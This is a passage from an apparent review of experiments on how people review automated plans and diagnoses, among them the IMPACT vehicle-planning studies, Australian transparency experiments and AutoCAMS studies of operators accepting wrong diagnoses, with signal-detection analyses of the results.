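In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the three kinds of message, so the messages are the most likely cause of a large difference between groups, such as the effect of reasons in the first experiment. The comparison between the experiments is weaker because the researchers recruited the two samples separately. People in the second experiment had lower complacency potential on average (36.8 compared with 39.9), so they may have reviewed proposals differently even with the same map.

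Signal detection measures help show what differed. The figures below treat each group's average as if it came from one reviewer. They are approximate because the averages combine people with very different habits, including some who accepted every wrong proposal.

| | Wrong proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no reason | 46% | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
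| First experiment, reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| First experiment, reason and time | 56% | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Second experiment, no reason | 83% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Second experiment, reason | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Second experiment, reason and time | 75% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The groups given no reasons are the easiest to compare, because they received the same messages from RoboLeader and only the map differed. People who saw hazards on both routes caught far more wrong proposals, which Wright and colleagues call strong evidence that knowing more about the environment reduces complacency. But they also refused sound proposals far more often. Their sensitivity was almost the same as in the first experiment, but they were more willing to refuse.

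The design may have encouraged this, because the alternative route had two hazards and the planned route had one, so a participant who simply counted icons would stay on the planned route. Wright and colleagues recognise this problem and say the low number of wrong acceptances is not very informative on its own. They also point out that participants in the first experiment had known almost nothing about the alternative route, so the second experiment didn't just add more information of the same kind.

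The groups given reasons are harder to compare across the two experiments because both the map and the messages changed. People given reasons accepted 2.1 fewer wrong proposals than people without them in the first experiment, and 0.1 fewer in the second. The difference between these effects has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.3, so it is probably not just sampling error. But it could have come from the fuller map, the longer messages, or the different participants. It could also have arisen because people in the second experiment accepted few wrong proposals even without reasons, so reasons could not reduce the number much.

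A better test would randomly assign people both a map and a kind of message, and put the same number of hazards on each route. It would also need a group that saw the map and command's messages but no proposal, to show how many people take the unnecessary detour on their own when they see a bomb icon on the planned route.

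## Choosing between two plans for a team of uncrewed vehicles

In the convoy experiments, people knew more about one route than the other, so their refusals were hard to interpret. IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project on planning for teams of uncrewed vehicles, used a more balanced task. An agent offered two plans for each mission, and the operator had to choose one.

In the first IMPACT experiment, people who saw the agent's reasons and uncertainty accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones. Researchers in Australia then ran a series of similar experiments. In most of them, people who saw more of the planner's workings accepted more good plans but did not reject more bad ones.

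### Plan A and plan B

The operator managed six simulated vehicles: two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For each mission a commander sent, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions, because the agent lacked a piece of intelligence or an update to the commander's instructions that the operator had. Four messages, such as patrol reports and news about the vehicles, arrived before each mission, and two were relevant.

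Suppose the commander orders a search of the waters around a friendly boat. Plan A sends the fastest vessel, and plan B sends a slower one whose sensors cover more of the area. A few minutes earlier, the operator received a message that the commander wants a thorough search, even if it takes longer. The agent never received that message, so it has made a good plan for the wrong goal. The operator should choose plan B.

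Someone who chose plan A every time would be right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. Reviewing the plans is useful only if the operator beats that score, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Rejecting the recommendation was also easy in this task because Plan B was ready to use. By contrast, a Boeing 757 pilot who objected to the automation's plan often had to reprogram it during a descent.

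### What an agent can show about its plan

The IMPACT displays followed a model of agent transparency that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model builds on an older theory of how people keep track of a situation, in which they notice what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. It has three matching levels: what the agent proposes, why it proposes this, and what it predicts, including how uncertain the predictions are.

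| What the agent shows | In the search mission |
|---|---|
| What it proposes | Send the fast vessel to search the area |
| Why | Speed counted for more than sensor coverage |
| What it predicts | The vessel will arrive first |
| How uncertain it is | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" |

The last entry is a real message from the first experiment, and the others are illustrations. In this mission, the reason is the most useful line, because the operator can compare it with the commander's message and see that the agent gave speed too much weight. The prediction might make plan A look better than it is. The agent never received the commander's message, so its warning about fog can't address the commander's wishes, although it might prompt the operator to think again.

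The experiments usually added these kinds of information cumulatively, so people who saw the agent's uncertainty also saw its reasons. This makes it hard to tell whether a benefit came from the latest addition alone or from the combination.

Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only two of the three levels, the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this. Leaving out the agent's reasons may be risky, because in the search mission it would remove the line that exposes the error.

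### Better choices at no extra cost

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant used three versions of the display, each for eight missions. The first showed only the two plans. The second added reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how much factors such as speed and coverage had counted. The third also marked what was uncertain, with a see-through wedge and a line of text.

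Bhaskara's review gives the rates in the first two rows below. The other rows are calculated from these rates, as if each average came from one reviewer.

| | Plans only | Reasons | Reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted plan A when it was better | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected plan A when it was worse | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All choices that were correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
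| Criterion (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

When people saw only the plans, they did little better than someone who always chose plan A. Showing them the machine's reasons as well made them better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rate of correct rejection by another 14 percentage points, without making people refuse more good plans.

People became better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones. Their sensitivity more than doubled, while their criterion, or general reluctance to reject proposals, barely changed. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not increase.

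It isn't obvious why uncertainty helped so much, since the agent's mistakes came from a lack of information. Perhaps being reminded that the agent could be wrong led people to check the messages again.

Errors may have been easier to catch than they would be at work, both because they were so frequent and because the information on the agent's display was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. The display showed the agent's actual reasons, so an operator could safely compare them with the messages.

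Each person saw only three faulty plans with each version of the display, so the experiment says little about how much individual operators differ.

### The display that people liked least

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up that separated the effect of showing predictions from the effect of showing uncertainty. In it, 53 students defended a military base with a mixed team of vehicles. All three displays gave the agent's reasons. The second added predictions, and the third added what the agent was uncertain about and what it had assumed as a result. In one message, for example, the agent was uncertain how long a search would take and assumed the missing man would be found quickly.

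Seeing an assumption like this helps the operator, who may know that it is false. If a patrol has just reported that the man is hiding, the operator can immediately see which part of the plan may fail.

People made more correct choices overall as the agent became more transparent, but it is less clear whether they caught more of the wrong plans, because the researchers' accounts differ. One account reports significant gains in both correct acceptance and correct rejection when the agent showed everything instead of only its reasons. A paper for NATO reports a significant separate effect only for correct acceptance.

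The total score depends more on how often people accepted good plans than on how often they rejected bad ones, because most of the agent's recommendations were right. If people accepted 90% of good plans instead of 80%, their total score would rise by about 6 percentage points even if they rejected no more bad ones. The first experiment is therefore the better evidence that transparency helps people reject bad plans.

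This time, people took longer to decide with the fullest display than with reasons alone, although they did not report a higher workload. They found it the least usable of the three displays, and they trusted the agent's suggestions most when the display showed predictions without uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an IMPACT interface, also found that usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance improved. Designers who choose a display by asking operators which one they prefer might therefore remove the uncertainty information, which helped operators most.

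### A planner that gets its sums wrong

Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, kept the choice between plan A and plan B but changed why the planner made errors. Their planner had all the relevant information but sometimes miscalculated.

In each mission, the participant chose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better one depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. The screen showed a weight for each factor, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Symbols on the map showed conditions that could change a vehicle's figures, such as a thunderstorm on its path.

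For example, travel time might have a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 36, but a storm will delay vehicle 1 by 14 minutes. The planner does not account for the storm and recommends vehicle 1. A participant with the simpler display has to find the storm on the map and add the delay to vehicle 1's travel time. The fuller display also has a bar for each vehicle's travel time, with a symbol above it for every condition the planner took into account. No storm symbol appears above vehicle 1's bar, so anyone who compares the bars with the map can find the mistake.

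But the fuller display also outlines in green the bar of the vehicle that the planner rates as better, and in this case it outlines the wrong one. A participant who looks only at the outlines will see more support for the bad plan than they would on the simpler display.

In some missions, the planner made an error too small to change which vehicle was better. The researchers included these missions so that people couldn't reject a plan just because they had spotted a mistake.

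### Discrimination or willingness to accept?

The table shows how people's decisions changed in these experiments when they saw more of the planner's workings.

| What the experiment examined | Faulty plans rejected | Ability to tell plans apart | Leaning towards acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency alone (2021) | Fewer | Worse | Stronger |
| A second task (2023) | Little or no gain | Better | Stronger |
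| Time pressure (2024) | Little or no gain | Better | Stronger |
| Confidence labels (2024) | No change | Better | Stronger |
| Choice of display, first experiment (2025) | No clear change | No change | Stronger |
| Choice of display, second experiment (2025) | No change | Probably better | Probably stronger |

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), the experiment on confidence labels, gives the fullest figures. It tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with a planner that was right 75% of the time. With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of sound plans, up from 86%, and rejected 73% of faulty ones, up from 72%. Their average d', which measures how well they told sound plans from faulty ones, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Their c rose from 0.25 to 0.39, meaning they leaned more towards acceptance.

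The fuller display helped students tell good plans from bad ones. They rejected fewer good plans as a result, but accepted as many faulty ones as before. If their sensitivity (d') had improved by the same amount and their response bias (c) had not changed, they would have caught roughly 5 percentage points more of the faulty plans.

Whether this counts as a success depends on how serious the consequences of a missed error are. If the two vehicles differ by a few minutes, fewer needless refusals are a clear benefit. If the wrong choice could lead to the loss of an aircraft, a display that doesn't help people catch more errors has failed at the main purpose of review.

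Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments in 2025 and found the same pattern. Transparency improved correct acceptance and discrimination, but not correct rejection, and it made people more inclined to agree. The pool evidently leaves out a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made discrimination worse, since discrimination improved in all four of the earlier experiments in the pool. The pooled result may therefore be somewhat too favourable.

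Two of the six were the 2025 experiments on letting people choose how much information to see, with 73 and 88 students. In the first, people who saw the fuller display accepted 92% of sound plans instead of 88%, but only because they were more willing to accept plans. They were no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones. In the second, the overall test for differences in this ability narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), although a direct comparison favoured the fuller display over the simpler one.

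In the first experiment, unlike in the group's earlier work, students had six seconds to look at the weights and conditions before the recommendation appeared. Tatasciore and colleagues think this preview may have weakened the benefit of the fuller display, perhaps because students had already taken in some of what it showed. But the students also switched between displays from one mission to the next, which could have disrupted their strategies. The experiment had no group without a preview, so it can't show whether the preview helped students review the plan.

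### Why did rejection improve in one task and not the other?

The source of the error may explain much of the difference. In the IMPACT task, an accurate display of the agent's reasons made its mistake easier to see, because the reasons conflicted with a message. In the Australian task, the mistake distorted the display. The missing symbol pointed to the error, but the bars and green outlines made the bad plan look well supported.

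As in the convoy task, a planner's reasons probably help most when the reviewer can check them against another source. The Australian students could check the reasons against the map, but they had to choose to look at it.

The tasks differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain. The IMPACT agent was wrong more often than most versions of the Australian planner, which may have kept people more alert. The IMPACT display also showed specific uncertainties. An experiment would have to include both kinds of error in one task to show which difference mattered.

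### When the planner is usually right

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a planner that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone could see the planner's final scores for each vehicle, and half could also see how it had calculated them.

People with the less reliable planner tended to make worse decisions about its sound plans when they saw only the final scores. This problem disappeared when they could see the calculations, because they could then judge each plan on its merits rather than by the planner's poor record.

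However, seeing the calculations did not make people better at rejecting faulty plans. People who could see the calculations rejected 76% of faulty plans from the less reliable planner but only 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less closely when the planner had a good record. This would fit the finding from visual search that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

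The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.04. People who saw only the final scores showed no significant drop, but the difference between the two displays could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The more reliable planner proposed at most 12 faulty plans in 120 missions, so each person's rejection rate depended on very few decisions.

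The experiment can't show exactly how transparency affected people's ability to tell sound plans from faulty ones. A decision on a sound plan counted as correct only if people accepted the plan and correctly said whether the planner's information was accurate. The share of correct decisions on sound plans rose from 88% to 94% when people saw the calculations, but some of that gain may have come from better judgements about the information rather than from accepting more sound plans.

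### Higher stakes and less time

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people check a plan more carefully when a mistake would cost them more. Participants lost more of their bonuses for mistakes on high-risk missions. On these missions, they checked the planner's advice more often and rejected more of its wrong recommendations, though they also reported a higher workload.

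Transparency did not make people's decisions more accurate, but they checked the advice less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk missions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because people reached the same accuracy with less effort. That is reasonable if the display is dependable. But people also lost some of the extra care they had taken when the stakes were higher, which could matter if the display were wrong in a way they had not seen before.

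The effect of stakes may not be robust. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of bonus in the first of their 2025 experiments, and it changed neither the accuracy of people's decisions nor how often they chose the fuller display. Losing part of a bonus is also much less serious than losing a crew, so people may respond differently to real stakes.

In a 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency helped people tell sound plans from faulty ones, mainly because they accepted more of the sound plans. It did not protect their decisions from the harmful effects of time pressure. A 2023 experiment had a similar result when people also had to do a second task.

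This is a little surprising, because the fuller display can save time, which ought to help most when people are in a hurry. In the experiment on confidence labels, people without the labels took an average of 10.7 seconds to make a correct decision with the fuller display and 11.9 seconds with the simpler one. Hurried people may read the conclusion by counting the green outlines, which takes a moment, but skip checking it by comparing each symbol with the map, which takes several seconds. This is a guess, because the researchers did not track where people looked.

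### Telling people how confident the planner is

In the 2024 experiment on confidence, half of the students saw each of the planner's recommendations labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The figures below are averages across the simpler and fuller displays.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
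|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Sound plans accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Faulty plans rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Student's choices that were correct | 82% | 88% |

Students who saw the confidence labels were quicker to agree with recommendations labelled high-confidence and more likely to refuse those labelled less confident. But they were no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones, and overall they did no better than students who had no labels. The labels changed only how willing students were to accept a recommendation, and the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out.

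The last row also shows that review improved accuracy when the planner was somewhat confident. Students were right 82% of the time, compared with the 60% they would have got by accepting everything. When the planner was highly confident, students were right 88% of the time, slightly below the 90% they would have got by accepting everything. In 100 such recommendations, a typical student caught about six of the ten faulty plans but refused about eight of the 90 sound ones. Reviewing these recommendations is worthwhile only if missing a faulty plan is worse than refusing a sound one.

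If the confidence labels are accurate, an organisation with little time for review could concentrate on the plans with low confidence. But a planner that lacks some information, as the IMPACT agent did, could label a wrong plan as high confidence. Reviewers who relied on the labels would then give less attention to the plans that most needed checking.

This may also be why the IMPACT uncertainty messages worked better. A message about fog gives a reviewer something specific to compare with the evidence, whereas a confidence label only indicates how carefully to check. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tasks were different.

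McGuirl and Sarter got a more favourable result when they gave pilots confidence information about icing advice. In their experiment, though, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could improve their results by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. The Australian planner was still right 60% of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting all of its low-confidence advice would have made students' decisions worse.

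### Showing the workings without a recommendation

If a recommendation makes people check less carefully, designers could show the planner's calculations and leave the choice to the operator. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Some saw no calculations, some saw the final scores, and some saw how the planner had reached them.

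Students chose the better vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without, and they decided faster with one. But they were slightly worse at judging whether the planner's scores or calculations were accurate when these came with a recommendation (93% compared with 94%, p = 0.04). This fits the idea that a recommendation discourages close reading, although a one-percentage-point difference has little practical importance.

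The experiment comes close to the comparison that the convoy study lacked, because the same people did similar missions with and without a proposal. But the overall averages don't show how much harm a wrong recommendation did. The planner recommended the wrong vehicle in only 17.5% of missions, so a large effect in those missions could be hard to see in the averages. For example, a recommendation that raised accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong would produce the same overall gain of 4 points.

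The scores and calculations improved students' choices only when a recommendation came with them. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the opposite. However, the difference in benefit with and without a recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28), so the calculations may also help a little on their own.

More detail did not always slow people down. Students took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with final scores, and 15.7 seconds when they could also see the calculations. A final score on its own is hard to check because the reader has to work it out again, and showing the steps reduces that work even though it adds reading.

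### Military pilots with a planning agent

Nearly all of these results come from students who had learned the task that day. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) reports a test of a planning agent at the Bundeswehr University Munich with ten professional military helicopter pilots, who averaged almost 2,500 flight hours. The pilots flew transport missions in a simulator while also managing three drones.

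During each mission, other units asked to borrow a drone. The pilot had to fit each request into the existing plan without disrupting the transport mission. In two of the six missions, pilots did this by hand. In two others, the agent offered a range of workable solutions without ranking them. In the remaining two, it proposed the solution it rated best, which the pilot could confirm or change.

The simulation froze without warning, and the pilots had to mark each drone's position on an empty map. They also drew a boundary around the area where they thought each drone might be.

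| | By hand | Range of solutions | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to deal with a request | 25.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in drone positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Size of area drawn around each drone | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

Pilots dealt with requests fastest when the agent made a single proposal, but they then had a poorer idea of where their drones were. They seem to have been aware of this, because they drew larger areas around their guesses and some said so. Roth and Schulte think people remember a plan better when they have worked through the decision themselves.

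These differences are tentative because the study had only ten pilots. Roth and Schulte say that their results are not significant, though they later describe some of the differences as significant. Part of the time saved may have come from the controls, since planning by hand meant pressing buttons that were far apart.

The study had no planted errors, so it can't show whether experienced pilots catch more faulty plans than students do. But it does suggest that even experienced pilots can lose track of a drone, which makes them less likely to notice when a later plan sends it from the wrong place. The range of solutions looks promising because pilots who had it kept track of the drones about as well as when they planned by hand. They were also almost as fast as with a single proposal, though they found it more work.

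Professionals might do better than the students because they have knowledge that a planner may lack, such as how a particular drone handles in fog, which should help them catch errors like those of the IMPACT agent. They might also do worse because they have other work to do while they review a plan, and in the Australian experiments transparency did not make up for the extra work.

Practice may matter too. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the fuller display made no difference in the first 50 missions, but students who used it in the last 50 were better at telling sound plans from faulty ones than those with the simpler one. Two and a half hours in a laboratory may be too short to show how much transparency can help someone who uses the same display every day. The student experiments don't show whether long experience would lead people to catch more faulty plans or only to accept sound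 ones more readily.

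## Checking the right data and still accepting a wrong diagnosis

In most of the experiments on vehicle plans, researchers recorded what people decided but not which evidence they looked at. A simulation called AutoCAMS makes it easier to study what people check because it hides each instrument reading until the operator clicks on it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used it to study people who accepted a wrong diagnosis, and found that many had opened every reading needed to check it.

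### A spacecraft cabin with hidden readings

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controls the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, a red alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the alarm turns green only if the repair was correct.

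An automated aid can display a diagnosis along with the alarm. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three versions of such an aid. The first gave only the diagnosis, and the second also listed actions for the operator to carry out. The third carried out the actions itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis, which is a form of management by consent.

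The operator can check a diagnosis by opening tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the operator also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required, so they could tell from the mouse clicks whether the operator had opened all of them.

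Operators had no deadline for a diagnosis, but they also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

### A nitrogen reading that disproved the diagnosis

In one case, the aid diagnosed a fault that would have left the nitrogen flow at its standard level, but the actual flow was much lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that the aid blames a faulty pressure sensor when the real problem is a partly blocked nitrogen valve. A faulty sensor reports the wrong pressure but doesn't affect the gas, so nitrogen should flow normally, whereas a blocked valve restricts the flow. An operator who checks the flow meter and finds a low value can therefore reject the diagnosis.

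To catch a wrong diagnosis, the operator has to remember what it predicts, open the right reading, take in the number, and notice that it doesn't fit. A mouse click shows only that the operator opened the reading. Three people in the experiment opened the flow reading, accepted the wrong diagnosis, and then told the researchers that the flow had been at its standard level.

### How many people followed the wrong diagnosis?

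The first experiment in the 2012 paper had 56 engineering students, 14 with each version of the aid and 14 with no aid. They spent a 4.5-hour session learning the system and had to pass a test. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one.

Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. At their error rate, about three of the 42 would have got it wrong. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference, so the aid probably caused many of the mistakes.

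The aid was still useful overall. When it was right, people with an aid chose the correct repair almost 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for people working alone. Its correct advice raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and its wrong advice lowered it by about 36. The aid would have to be right about 80% of the time to break even, by the same calculation as for the icing displays, and it was right in 18 of 19 cases. The break-even point is very approximate, though, because the figure for wrong advice comes from a single fault.

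The three versions misled similar numbers of people: six with the diagnosis alone, seven with the list of actions, and five with the version that carried out the repair. In the icing experiment, commands did more harm than status information, but with only 14 people per version, the AutoCAMS experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

In the second experiment, 88 engineering students used only the version that carried out the repair. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the results. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and the other half saw 20. Some students in each half had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

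*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an earlier experiment that used a version that gave a diagnosis and a list of actions. The table shows the three together.

| | People with an aid | Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 17 (74%) | 3 or 4 |
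| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 18 (43%) | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 5 or 20 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 |

The entry "3 or 4" is approximate because Bahner and colleagues give only a percentage, 20%. In a fourth experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of them followed a wrong diagnosis, and that only a minority of those who did had checked all the necessary information.

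The rates at which people accept wrong diagnoses vary too much to give a typical figure. Some of the variation probably comes from how much people checked. In Bahner and colleagues' study, people opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. In the two later experiments, people opened more than 90% of the necessary ones. The gap is large, though the figures may not cover the same set of readings.

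A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make people more likely to accept the wrong one. In the second experiment, six of 44 people followed it after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 after 20. This is a little surprising if complacency builds up with good experience, but both runs lasted a few hours at most.

### Not looking and not noticing

The people who followed a wrong diagnosis had failed in at least two ways. Seven of the 18 in the first of the 2012 experiments, and six of the 11 in the second, had not opened all the evidence. They fit the definition of complacency, at least if the aid wasn't reliable enough to justify skipping the rest.

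The rest had opened everything they needed but still accepted the diagnosis. They might have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, or they might not have noticed it.

To find out which, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person decided. They asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the person had checked, and how those readings related. Of the five people who had opened everything and accepted the wrong diagnosis, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these were the people who thought the nitrogen flow was standard, and the fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. The fifth person knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

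The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Failing to recall readings was much less common among the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis. Only four of them could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

The questions came after the decision, so they can't fully separate what people saw from what they remembered. Someone might have read the low flow correctly, failed to see why it mattered, and then forgotten the number. When asked, they might have inferred it from the diagnosis they had just accepted. This would also explain why all three wrong answers about the flow matched the aid's diagnosis.

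The first experiment provides some evidence that doesn't depend on memory. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. People who missed it spent about as long as usual, which suggests they never noticed anything odd. Manzey and colleagues note that Schriver and colleagues found something similar among expert pilots, who paid more attention to the relevant cues when there was a failure.

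Thirteen of the 14 unaided people identified the fault, so the readings were clear enough for most trained people to interpret. One explanation for the difference is that unaided operators have to use the readings to work out what is wrong, while someone given a diagnosis already has an answer and can open the readings without using them to decide anything.

### Does experience of failures improve checking?

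Warning people that an aid may fail doesn't seem to be enough, because the researchers had warned everyone in these experiments. They also tested whether letting people experience a failure helps.

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the result depended on the kind of failure. During training, half the participants used an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults. The other half only heard that failures were possible. In the main session, the aid missed two more faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis.

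| | Experienced missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 19 | 14 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The training made people much better at noticing the first fault that the aid missed. By the second missed fault, the group without this training had nearly caught up, probably because they had experienced a missed alarm themselves. But although the trained group had learned to distrust the alarm, they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other group, and about the same share of each group followed the wrong diagnosis.

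Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse. People who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. So experiencing failures in training seems to improve the particular kind of checking that would have caught them.

The second of the 2012 experiments gives the best evidence that experience also helps people reject a wrong diagnosis, though they gained this experience during the main session, not in training. Two of the 44 people who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The researchers' chi-square test gives a p-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives about 0.05. The benefit is plausible but not firmly established, and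 its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear how the experience helped. Among the people who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not, and did not take significantly longer to check a diagnosis. That gap seems too small to explain the whole difference in mistakes, so they may also have read the numbers more attentively.

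The operators' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. A manager who measured only trust might have wrongly concluded that the operators were becoming less careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 2012 results are compatible with this, since two people still followed the second wrong diagnosis, but the results also suggest that experiencing the right kind of failure can reduce the bias. The experiment took only a few hours, so it can't show whether the effect would last through months of working with a reliable aid.

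### Time pressure and the order of advice

In the first of the 2012 experiments, people whose aid carried out the repair took about 21 seconds to settle on a diagnosis, compared with 28 for people using the other two versions of the aid, even though the diagnoses were the same. They also skipped more of the adjustments needed to verify the most complex faults.

In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, the aid instead carried out its repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the repair themselves. This suggests that a short compulsory wait might encourage checking. But Manzey and colleagues point out that the two groups were under different time pressure and that people improved a lot with practice, so the result is hard to interpret. An aid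 that acts without approval is also more dangerous if the operator is busy with something else.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, by Rieger and Manzey, gives more direct evidence on time pressure, from experiments that used visual search instead of AutoCAMS. Time pressure made people's decisions worse, and an automated aid reduced this harm only if its advice came after the person had made their own assessment. This supports having people decide before they see the aid's advice, which the storm experiment suggested but did not test.

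An operator in a control room should not necessarily diagnose a fault before seeing the aid's answer. A first assessment may take only a moment in visual search, but in AutoCAMS it would mean doing most of the work the aid is supposed to save. Seeing the aid's advice after making their own assessment also did not ensure that people in Rieger and Manzey's experiments used it well, since they mostly did worse with the aid than the aid would have done alone.

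The AutoCAMS experiments did not vary how much time people had. They can't show whether the people who failed to take in a reading were hurrying, distracted by the other tasks, or expecting the aid to be right.

### What a log of opened evidence can prove

Organisations often record who approved something and which files or screens they opened before approving it. The AutoCAMS results show that such a record can be complete even when the reviewer has missed the fault.

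In the first of the 2012 experiments, at least 31% of the people who opened every necessary reading still followed the wrong diagnosis. Eleven people did so, and 24 others did not follow the diagnosis. The share is 11 of 35 if all 24 opened every necessary reading, and higher if some did not. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at least 5 of 82, or 6%.

A log is still useful for finding people who haven't looked. Bahner and colleagues compared how many of the relevant readings people had opened during the first nine faults of the session, when the aid was working reliably. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89%, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But once nearly everyone opens nearly everything, as in the later experiments, the log is little help in predicting who will catch an error. People may also open screens just to complete the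 log if they know a manager will inspect it.

Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at a reading after opening it, which a mouse click can't. But people can look at a reading without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the display showing the automation's current mode and still made mistakes about which mode it was in.

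The time spent on each reading may be more informative, since the people who caught the error slowed down when a reading contradicted the diagnosis. But a long look can also mean that someone is confused or thinking about something else. Asking reviewers to enter the value they saw and say whether it fits the diagnosis would be more direct. Someone who had to type in the nitrogen flow while it was on the screen would find it harder to mistake a low value for a standard one. The AutoCAMS experiments did not test this, and people might start entering values as a matter of routine.

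The best way to test whether reviewers detect errors is to give them a mix of sound proposals and proposals with known errors, and count how many of each they reject.

### From a diagnosis to a multi-step plan

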